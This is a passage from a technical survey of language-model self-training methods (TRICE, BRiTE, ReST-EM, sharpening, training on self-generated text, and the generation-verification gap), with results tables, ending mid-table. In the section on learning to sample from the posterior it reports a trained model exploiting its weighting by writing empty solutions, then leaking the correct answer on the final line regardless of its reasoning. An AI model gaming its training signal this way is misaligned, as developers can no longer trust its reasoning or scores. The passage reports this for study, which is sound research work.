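Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, designed a method called TRICE that gives hard problems the same weight as easy ones. It stores one solution for each training problem, which the model first writes with the help of a prompt that may include the answer. Each training step then does the following for a small batch of problems:

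1. The current model writes a new solution to each problem without seeing the answer.
2. If the new solution is correct, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
3. Training makes the stored solutions more likely, skipping any problem that does not yet have a correct one.

The stored solution forms a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the model stayed fixed, then after its first replacement the stored solution would be an exact sample from the posterior. A problem with a 90% success rate gets a new solution almost every time it comes up, while one with a 10% success rate gets a new solution about every tenth time. Both still contribute one solution whenever they appear in a batch. The disadvantage is that a hard problem's stored solution may come from a much earlier version of the model.

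TRICE also learns from failures, which makes the updates less noisy. When the model solves most of a batch, another correct solution adds little information, so TRICE gives it less weight, about a tenth as much at 90% accuracy. When an attempt fails, training makes the stored solution more likely and the failed one less likely.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They froze the model's parameters and trained only a short set of input vectors placed before the prompt. The table shows greedy accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, and the share of GSM8K training problems for which the method found a correct solution. The rejection-sampling baseline draws several solutions and trains on the correct ones, much as ReST-EM does.

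| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K training problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% | not reported |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

TRICE clearly beat STaR, which had no usable solution for almost a fifth of the GSM8K problems. TRICE also beat rejection sampling by 8 points on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training examples, but trailed it by 3 points on GSM8K, which has about 7,500. Continuing to train on every hard problem may matter most when there are few problems to learn from. The GSM8K result contradicts the paper's claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling on both benchmarks.

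### Learning to sample from the posterior

Rejection sampling and TRICE both rely on the model to find a correct solution by itself. Another option is to train a second model, q, to approximate the posterior, but q can learn to exploit the weights. Phan and colleagues tried such a method, with weights of the same form as BoLT's, and the solutions shrank until they were empty. They attribute this to p/q usually being a little below 1 for each token, with rare large exceptions that a small sample misses. If the typical ratio were 0.99, a 100-token solution would have a weight of 0.37 and a 300-token solution a weight of 0.05, so training would favour short solutions.

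Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but q then learned another shortcut. It wrote almost the same text as a model that was not given the answer until the final line, where it gave the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues report a similar tendency to leak the answer into the reasoning. To avoid it, they have the ordinary model write reasoning without seeing the answer, and train q, which does see the answer, to imitate the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The method then samples several pieces of reasoning from q for each question and scales their weights to add up to 1, so that easy questions do not dominate.

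They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 21.4% before training and 51.4% after fine-tuning on reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. Adding selected reasoning from q raised the average to 55.7%. When the added reasoning came from a model that had not seen the answer, the average was 48.2%, lower than with the stronger models' reasoning alone. The hint evidently mattered, but most of the improvement over the base model came from the stronger models' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained for just one round, so their results do not show whether the loop is worth repeating.

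BRiTE, a method introduced by Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BRiTE*, trains q by reinforcement learning. In one version, q writes working z for a problem x with known answer y*, and its reward is log p(z, y* | x), where p is the model from the previous round. A bonus for variety, −log q(z), keeps q from producing only the single most probable solution. The average reward including this bonus is

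Σ q(z) · [log p(z, y* | x) − log q(z)]

which is the evidence lower bound itself. Reinforcement learning thus carries out the E-step directly, and its best possible result is the posterior. The M-step fine-tunes the starting model on solutions written by q. A second version of the reward adds a score from an outside checker.

In tests on four small instruction-tuned models, BRiTE scored between 0.8 and 5 points higher than rejection sampling on GSM8K and MATH. A later experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and about 40,000 problems produced a much larger difference. Averaged over six tests, the base model scored 18.3%, rejection sampling 27.1% and BRiTE 42.6%. But rejection sampling had only two attempts per problem, while BRiTE's reinforcement learning used eight for every problem in a batch. Nearly all of BRiTE's gain over the base model came from reinforcement learning with an answer checker, which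 had already raised the score to 41.7% before the M-step. The fine-tuning that completes the round added less than one point.

### What the 1/T theorem assumes

Zhong and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Let θ* be the best possible parameters and D the KL divergence from the first model's output distribution to the one under θ*. The theorem says that, for the best of the T rounds,

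log p(success; θ*) − log p(success; θ) ≤ D / T

Doubling the number of rounds therefore halves the upper limit on the shortfall, but the actual error may shrink much faster, as it did in the genetics example.

The proof relies on three strong assumptions:

- Both steps are exact. In the experiments, reinforcement learning only approximates the posterior, and fine-tuning only approximates the best fit.
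- The score of each solution depends linearly on a fixed, possibly infinite, set of features. A neural network learns new features as it trains.
- The log-probability of success is a concave function, which has no inferior peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. Expectation-maximisation can get stuck even on a simple mixture of clusters, so this is a lot to assume of a language model.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem without the third assumption. In at least one of the T rounds, the change in the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, is no larger than the total gain in log-probability divided by T. A model that starts at 42% accuracy can gain at most 0.868 in log-probability before it reaches 100%, so over 20 rounds the smallest change is at most 0.043. The loop must therefore slow down at some point, but it could do so with the model stuck at 30% accuracy.

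### ReST-EM's results in 2023

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The scores are now dated. Their best single-attempt score on MATH was 41.9%, while one of the 32-billion-parameter models that Zhou and colleagues trained in 2025 reached 93.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

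On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model improved over three rounds, although most of the gain came in the first. It scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether the extra rounds were necessary, Singh and colleagues also trained the model for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, and it scored 40.3%.

The two-route model suggests why repeating the loop could be better than sampling more. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of the old model's posterior but do not change it. With unlimited samples, one round raises accuracy from 42% to only 56%, while three rounds raise it to 82%. On MATH, the difference was only 1.6 points. It could partly be luck, because training runs were too expensive to repeat, and another of the paper's experiments showed a slight drop when the number of training problems rose from 2,000 to 4,000.

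On APPS, almost all the improvement came in the first round. Further rounds lowered scores on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems first used to test Codex.

The trained model also beat the base model on pass@k for every number of samples tested, and its lead was usually largest at k = 1. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 64 samples, scored 48.8% on MATH with the trained model and 44.0% with the base model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a single attempt by the trained model may still fall short of what many attempts can achieve.

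Singh and colleagues also found that a model can learn more from its own solutions than from human ones. They took about 5,000 MATH problems and trained one model on a human solution to each and another on a single correct solution written by the model. The second did better, and they suspect this is because model-written solutions are closer to what the model would normally write.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of problems

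Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round of ReST-EM, on both MATH and APPS, while accuracy on the test problems either fell or barely rose after the first round. The gap widened because the model was increasingly learning the particular training problems. APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH, which probably explains why the overfitting was worse there. These results are consistent with the theory, because the guarantee of expectation-maximisation covers only the training problems.

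Overfitting can build up over rounds even when each round restarts from the base model, probably because the training data carries it over. A model that has memorised solutions to the training problems will write them again when it generates the next dataset, and the checker will accept them every time. Phan and colleagues saw signs of this in STaR. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the training loss for entire solutions fell below 0.01, so the model would typically reproduce a training solution word for word more than 99% of the time. The next round would then train on practically the same data. TRICE can still overfit to the questions, but it keeps drawing new solutions to them.

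More problems should help too. One round of ReST-EM with only 1,000 MATH problems brought a substantial gain, and larger sets generally did better. Training in each M-step stops when results on a separate validation set stop improving, which limits overfitting within a round but cannot make the problems more varied.

### Restarting from the base model

ReST-EM fine-tunes the base model in every round, whereas the original Reinforced Self-Training continued from the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches using PaLM 2-S*, a smaller model for programming. Both did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the base model did much better on HumanEval, which was not used in training.

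When training continues from round to round, changes that suit only the training problems can add up in the parameters. If each round restarts from the base model, the final model has been fine-tuned only once, however many rounds produced its data, and it keeps more of its general ability. The ReST-EM models also showed no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard. But the direct comparison covers only one model and one pair of programming tests, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

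Training on successes can damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, as well as its accuracy on other tasks. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, reports that this kind of training often makes calibration much worse. One possible reason is that the filter removes all the wrong answers, so the training data never shows the model when it should have been unsure.

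### When no single answer is correct

A request for advice or a summary has many good responses, so a checker cannot simply compare the result with a known answer. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) extended the loop to such tasks by measuring how close a response is to a good reference response. The hidden variable consists of a principle for improving a draft, such as "Directness", and the revised response.

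In the E-step, the model writes a draft, sees the reference and proposes several principles that would bring the draft closer to it. The model then revises the draft according to each principle without seeing the reference, so that it cannot copy the reference text. The software scores each revision by its overlap in wording with the reference, and discards the example if no revision scores higher than the draft. In the M-step, the model learns to write the sequence of draft, principle and revision. Ramji and colleagues describe this as a form of Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation.

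The experiments ran for four rounds on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, the win rate rose from 26.9% to 33.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 30.2% to 38.4% for Granite-3.1-8B and from 30.4% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning directly on the reference responses brought no improvement.

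The principles accounted for only part of the gain, since a version trained on the revised responses without the draft or the principle achieved between two thirds and three quarters of it. Overlap in wording is also a much weaker test than a known answer, because a good response can use entirely different words from the reference.

Llama and Granite peaked in the third round and stayed level or dropped slightly in the fourth, while Qwen continued to improve. The average gain in AlpacaEval win rate over the starting models was 9.2 points after three rounds and about 8.2 after four. Because every round used new prompts, repeated training on the same problems cannot explain why the gains stopped. The models also proposed fewer new principles with each round and reused old ones more often.

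Zhong and colleagues likewise found little benefit in repeating BRiTE, even with an answer checker. The first round on Qwen2.5-7B more than doubled the average score across six tests, to 42.6%, and the second raised it to 43.0%.

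## How a model can gain from its own outputs without new information

Each verdict from an answer checker brings in information from outside the model, so it is no mystery that training on the verdicts can help. It is harder to see how a model could improve when its developers train it only on its own outputs and nothing outside checks them. There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Processing a model's outputs cannot add information about the world.
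2. The loop uses only those outputs.
3. Therefore the loop cannot improve the model.

### The premises

The first premise is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that somebody has collected, and Y anything computed from X, with or without random choices. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states the theorem as

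I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

In a self-training loop, X is the model before a round and Y is the model after it. Sampling is random, but *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness adds no information about the world unless it is correlated with the world. If nothing in a model's training bears on a town's population, generating a million guesses will not reveal it.

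The second premise is false for most of the methods described so far. ReST-EM, STaR and TRICE compare solutions with known answers, and each right-or-wrong verdict can add at most one bit of information. Kim and colleagues included real documents in the prompt when they trained a model on its own paraphrases. The inequality still holds in these cases, but X includes the answers or the documents, so the upper limit is higher. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* uses the term "information-closed" only for loops without such input.

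A loop described as "self-improvement" may still use outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), uses the term for any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it includes a teacher model or an outside verifier.

BoLT's fixed-text experiment used real text in every round, but the text and the starting model never changed, so any gain in later rounds over the first must have come from making better use of the same information.

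A model can get better at a task without gaining information. The argument that a model cannot improve from its own outputs relies on the unstated premise that improvement requires new information. The starting digits of a Sudoku puzzle determine the finished grid, so the grid contains no information that the puzzle lacked, but it is much more useful to somebody who needs the answer quickly.

### Knowledge that is costly to reach

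In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) consider self-training loops that receive no outside information. They accept that such training cannot create information, but argue that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract. Training can do that computation in advance and store the result in the parameters, so that a single sample is then enough to retrieve it.

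Huang and colleagues' main example is the difference between scoring a text and finding the best one. Computing the probability of a given text takes one pass through the model. Finding the most probable text is much harder because there are so many candidates. They prove that it is NP-hard even for a fairly simple kind of language model, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof constructs a model whose most probable output solves a well-known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The model's parameters determine the solution, but a random sample is very unlikely to contain it.

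Mutual information ignores how much computation is needed, so it cannot capture this difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure of information for an observer with limited computing power, and by this measure even a deterministic program can create information. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to self-training and concludes that the generated data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model to learn from. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) presents a sceptical view of self-improvement in language models, but also argues that extra computation can make more of the information in fixed data accessible, up to a limit.

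So the argument does not prove that self-training cannot improve a model. Whether real models contain much useful hidden knowledge, and whether training can bring it out, are separate questions.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues propose a specific way of bringing it out, which they call sharpening. It shifts a model's probability towards the outputs that the model already scores highest. The score can be anything the model computes by itself, such as a written judgement of its own answer. Their theory uses the simplest option, the log-probability of the whole output y under the starting model:

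score(y | x) = log p(y | x)

Let y* be the output with the highest score for prompt x. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the model must write y* at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of the prompts.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, can miss y*. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete output has a probability of 20%. After B it always continues in the same way, so that output, which is y*, has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A and so produces one of the 20% outputs. It is guaranteed to find y* when y* has a probability above 50%, because the token that leads to y* is then more probable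 at each step than all the alternatives combined. Sharpening therefore only needs to raise the probability of y* above 50% for greedy decoding to find it.

The simplest training method looks like one round of ReST-EM without the answer checker. For each prompt, the software keeps only the output with the highest score out of N. A second method uses reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If the penalty has weight β, the best solution gives each output a probability proportional to

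p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 this squares the probabilities, so an output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to y*.

BoLT's selection has no further effect once the model samples exactly from its posterior, whereas sharpening would keep concentrating the probability even then.

### How many samples sharpening needs

A method based on sampling can learn y* only if it samples y*. If y* has probability p, the chance that N samples include it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Ten samples include y* 89% of the time when p is 0.2, but only 1% of the time when p is 0.001. In the second case, a 90% chance of including y* requires about 2,300 samples.

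Huang and colleagues summarise this cost in a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

A high coefficient means poor coverage. It is 5 if every prompt is like the first case and 1,000 if every prompt is like the second. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If 90% of prompts are like the first case and 10% are like the second, the coefficient is about 105.

Two theorems relate C to m, the total number of samples over all prompts. Let |Π| be the number of different models that training could produce. Leaving out constant factors, the lower bound is

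m ≥ C · log |Π| / (ε² · [1 + log(C/ε)])

In the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs at least this many to push y* past 50% on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. The upper bound concerns the simple method of keeping the best of N and fine-tuning. Again without constant factors, the number of samples that is enough for it to succeed with probability 1 − ρ is

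m = C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

For fixed δ and ρ, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so no other method of this type can do much better in the worst case. Doubling C roughly doubles the number of samples, and halving ε roughly quadruples it.

Some of this sampling can be avoided if the number of samples varies from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues describe a rule that stops sampling once the best output so far is probable enough that a better one is unlikely. With δ = 0.1, it stops after 15 samples if the best output has a probability of 0.2, and after about 3,000 if the probability is 0.001. The rule changes the ε² in the bounds to ε. They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on C, but their clearest example is a linear model much simpler than a neural network.

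The upper bound assumes that the network can represent the sharpened model, which is not guaranteed. Huang and colleagues construct a model with outputs only two tokens long for which no model of the same type, even with larger parameters, can give y* a probability above 50%.

Long outputs are a more practical difficulty. If a solution has 200 tokens and each token has a probability of 95%, the whole solution has a probability of 0.0035%, and a model would need about 66,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing it. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which outputs nearly as probable as y* count as successes. They cite evidence that models often produce a good answer within a modest number of samples, but a good answer can take many forms, so the models may still rarely produce any particular text.

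Experiments also suggest that a model must already be fairly good to improve in this way. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes Gemma 3 models trained on logic puzzles using their own judgements instead of known answers. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31% in relative terms. The paper estimates that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles. It attributes this to errors in the weaker model's judgements, which is a different problem from poor coverage.

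### When the most probable answer is wrong

The theorems guarantee that the model will write y* more often. They do not guarantee that y* is correct.

Suppose a question invites a common misconception. The model gives the misconception 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. The coverage coefficient is only 2, so sharpening is easy. A set of ten samples includes the misconception 99.9% of the time, and the misconception scores highest whenever it appears. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore lowers accuracy from 40% to about 0.1%, and fine-tuning on the selected answers trains the model to give the misconception.

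A rising average can hide such losses. If sharpening succeeds completely, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right. Suppose that 30% of the questions in a test are like the one above, and that on the other 70% the right answer is the most probable one, at 50%. Sharpening then raises accuracy by 23 points, from 47% to 70%, but the model now always fails on the 30% of questions that it used to answer correctly 40% of the time.

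### Choosing the best of 50 answers

Huang and colleagues first tested sharpening without any training. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 from each of seven models, most of them small and open, and kept each model's most probable answer. The six tasks were MATH, GSM8K, ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions), and college-level biology, physics and chemistry.

The selected answers were more accurate than single random samples for every model on every task. Greedy decoding is harder to beat, because it already approximates sharpening and takes little compute. Huang and colleagues report an improvement over greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task, and a decline in the other 18. The median change was a relative gain of only 1.6%. Mistral-7B improved on five of the six tasks, including a 26% gain on MATH, while GPT-3.5 improved on only two. Llama3.2-3B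 had both the largest gain, 127% in physics, and the largest loss, 15% in biology.

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases more samples lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues found two reasons for these drops. Some models were so weak at a task that their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, selection favoured answers that were too short, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text and an answer with no working can easily score higher than a careful solution. This happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 12%.

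Two other scores generally did better. One is the log-probability divided by the length of the answer. The other is majority voting, which in effect adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same final answer. Voting helps when a correct solution can be written in many ways, each improbable on its own.

For most questions, at least one of the 50 answers was correct, so Huang and colleagues suggest that a better way of scoring them could achieve more. This is a fair point for mathematics, but on true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, 50 random guesses would also nearly always include the right answer.

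### Training on the selected answers

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. Each fine-tuned model needs only one sample per question instead of 50. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding with the original model, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Task | Relative gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
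| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% | 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | 12.5% | 1.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% | 5.6 |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, so training can give a model at least some of the benefit of sampling 50 times. But these were combinations for which selection at test time had looked especially promising, and each figure is for the best point reached during training. Phi3.5-Mini did not quite match the accuracy of choosing among 50 answers. Mistral-7B got much worse at first and spent about 90% of its training recovering. On GSM8K, accuracy fluctuated widely during training, and log-probability predicted it less reliably than on the other tasks.

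Each model went through the procedure once, with scores from the original model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can improve without outside information, but does not show whether a second round would improve it further.

### Training on unprompted text

Sharpening still selects among outputs and uses prompts that direct the model to a task. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed both the selection and the task prompts. They gave base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, only the start-of-text marker and let them continue freely. They then fine-tuned the models on about 5 million tokens of the unfiltered output.

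Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. The gains on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) lasted throughout training. On GSM8K, text sampled at temperature 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that then faded. The same amount of ordinary human text did not produce the gains in mathematics and code, so gentle extra training alone cannot explain them. By contrast, LLaMA-3.2-1B made small gains on multiple-choice tests and none in mathematics, and it got considerably worse at code.

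Alemohammad and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model on text from other models. None worked as well as its own text, but text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came closest. Text from the more capable but differently trained Qwen3-8B helped less, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often made the model worse. They conclude that self-training can bring out abilities the model already has if source and student are compatible. But they did not measure what makes two models compatible, and they acknowledge that this explanation remains a hypothesis. For now, the main way to find out whether a text suits a model is to train the model on it.

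Sharpening does not explain these results well. Training on text sampled at a temperature below 1 should sharpen a model, but the largest early gain on GSM8K came from text sampled at 1.25. The Qwen model assigned the tokens in that text an average probability of only about one in 9,000, so much of the text was probably close to nonsense. It is hard to see how the model could have learned mathematics from its content.

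Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models for three rounds, using a billion tokens of new self-generated text in each round. In the runs without prompts, the 7-billion model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13-billion model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text rose from 11.0 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to 10.2 for the larger one, although the larger model's perplexity first dropped to 9.3 in round one. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real text did not prevent the decline. Keeping only a third of the generated text, chosen by its perplexity, did not improve on the original model either.

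*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) supports the finding on perplexity. After five rounds of training on its own text, Pythia-160M had 2.13 times the perplexity of a copy trained on real text for just as long. For Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 1.46.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Qwen and LLaMA study | OLMo study |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 and 1 billion parameters | 7 and 13 billion parameters |
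| Generated text | 5 million tokens, repeated 40 times | 1 billion new tokens per round |
| Rounds | 1 | 3 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00006 and 0.00009 |
| Mathematics and code tests | Yes | No |

The OLMo models trained on at least five times as many tokens in each round, with a learning rate 60 to 90 times higher, so they probably moved much further from their starting point. When Nakamura and colleagues used the same settings with a billion tokens of real text, the smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3, which shows that the learning rate was not too high for all data. It may still have been too high for a model's own text, and the team did not try a lower one.

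The choice of tests also affects the comparison, because the Qwen model's most distinctive gains were in mathematics and code, which the OLMo study did not test. On the tests that both studies used, the results disagree less than they seem to. After one round of training on text that began with 64 real tokens, the smaller OLMo model rose from 72.6 to 73.0 on ARC-Challenge and from 81.3 to 81.8 on HellaSwag, the two tests on which Qwen's gains lasted. Gains this small could be due to chance, and both had disappeared by the third round.

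The model family may be just as important. Alemohammad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even random or incorrect rewards made a Qwen model better at mathematics but did not help LLaMA or OLMo models. Running their gentler procedure on OLMo-2 would help separate the effect of the model family from that of the training settings.

The studies agree that a model can get worse at predicting real text while getting better at a test. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained Pythia models, whose original training data is public, and found that self-training could lower the probability the models gave to real passages from that data. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the number of text passages that Pythia-6.9B could recite word for word fell from about 540 to 34, while its ARC-Challenge score rose by about 2.5 points. They see this as evidence that the gains do not come from rehearsing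 memorised text, but it could also be an early sign that the model is losing rare content.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-improvement probably come from human-designed methods that "inject external intelligence". Their results are good evidence that plain copying does not work at these settings. They are weaker evidence about sharpening, because the perplexity filter compared unrelated texts with one another and never chose the best of many answers to the same question. Outside information can also easily enter through the choice of when to stop training. The gain on GSM8K faded, so a developer who wanted to keep it would have to stop at the right moment, and could recognise that moment only by using a test with known answers.

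## Why gains shrink from round to round

ReST-EM had a reliable answer checker, and its later rounds brought little improvement mainly because the model overfitted its training problems. A model that judges its own answers has a further problem, because after a few rounds its judgements no longer help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this by measuring the effects of judging and retraining separately.

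### The generation-verification gap

In their framework, the model writes many answers to each question, judges them itself and then trains on the ones it accepts. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from the filtering alone, before any retraining:

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

The model never sees the correct answers, but the researchers need them to calculate the gap.

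Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then pa / [pa + (1 − p)b], and subtracting p leaves

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If p = 50% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the model accepts a = 80% of the right answers and b = 40% of the wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points. The gap is zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, because p(1 − p) is then zero. It is also zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

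A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however good its judgement. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the distance to a perfect score and averages over the questions. In the example, the gap is about 17 points out of a possible 50, so the relative gap is about a third.

Retraining reproduces the accepted answers only approximately. If the retrained model's accuracy differs from theirs by no more than a fitting error ε, then

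new accuracy − old accuracy ≥ gap − ε

For a round to succeed, the model's answers must vary, its judgements must carry information about which answers are right, and the retraining must be faithful. Greedy decoding fails the first requirement because it gives the same answer every time.

### How the gap depends on the model and the task

Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one judgement per answer. The simplest of their judging methods uses the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct". In others, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K when only answers with a score of at least 8 are kept.

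| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The gap itself shows no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap rises as models get larger. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, and they conjecture that it follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One exception in their full results is Qwen-1.5, whose relative gap drops from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion. The pattern also did not appear in two families of instruction-tuned Qwen models.

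Results depend heavily on how answers are judged. With the probability of "Correct" as the score, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points under one cut-off and lost 6.6 under another. Song and colleagues cite this model as an example when they conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but the 4.6-point gain makes that conclusion too strong. Written judgements were more dependable and always gave medium-sized and large models a positive gap on GSM8K.

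When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers. Better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. This suggests one reason why gains shrink from round to round. Each round improves the answers, so the judge must also improve to keep the gap the same.

Song and colleagues found almost nothing to gain on trivia questions. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap never exceeded 0.8 points for any model, though the models' accuracy ranged from about 6% to 46%. They suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so judging an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

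Later work complicates this explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout training whether the models could state each fact and whether they could recognise it. The models consistently learned to recognise facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated facts weakened recall more than recognition. When they changed the answer to a fact that a model had learned, the model gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

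The two studies are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested recognition by giving the model a candidate answer, while self-training can only select from answers the model writes itself. If a model recognises a fact but never produces it, both p in the formula above and the gap are zero. Better recognition would help only with facts that the model gets right some of the time.

When Song and colleagues tested models on 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, Qwen-2 7B and nearly all the others gained practically nothing from checking their answers, although sudoku should be the ideal case because checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but the answers it accepted were right almost 26% of the time, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 5.5 points for Llama-3.1 70B and 1.2 points for Qwen-1.5 72B. Song and colleagues suspect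 that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku grids. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues also warn that the gap is not universal and depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the generator and verifier.

### Repeated rounds of self-judgement

Song and colleagues then repeated the whole loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using written right-or-wrong verdicts. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. On MATH it took four rounds. Larger models may have more to gain, but they did not keep improving for longer in these experiments. BoLT's few-shot scores levelled off about as quickly, although it selects thoughts differently.

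Part of the first-round improvement did not come from selection, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more than the gap could account for. GSM8K's strict scoring accepts an answer only in a fixed format, while lenient scoring finds the number wherever it appears. The two scores differed before training but agreed after one round, so the models had learned to format their answers correctly. Song and colleagues therefore prefer the gap to a before-and-after comparison, in which learning the format would look like better reasoning.

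The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. A single attempt became more likely to succeed, but even with many attempts the model no longer solved some questions that it had occasionally answered correctly before.

An invented example shows how these results can be consistent with each other. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy on every question. On three quarters of the questions, it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. On the remaining quarter, it accepts 40% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Each round then doubles the odds of a right answer on the first group and halves them on the second.

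| Rounds completed | Accuracy, well-judged questions | Accuracy, badly judged questions | Overall accuracy | Gain in points | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | | 99.9% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 58% | 8.3 | 99.6% |
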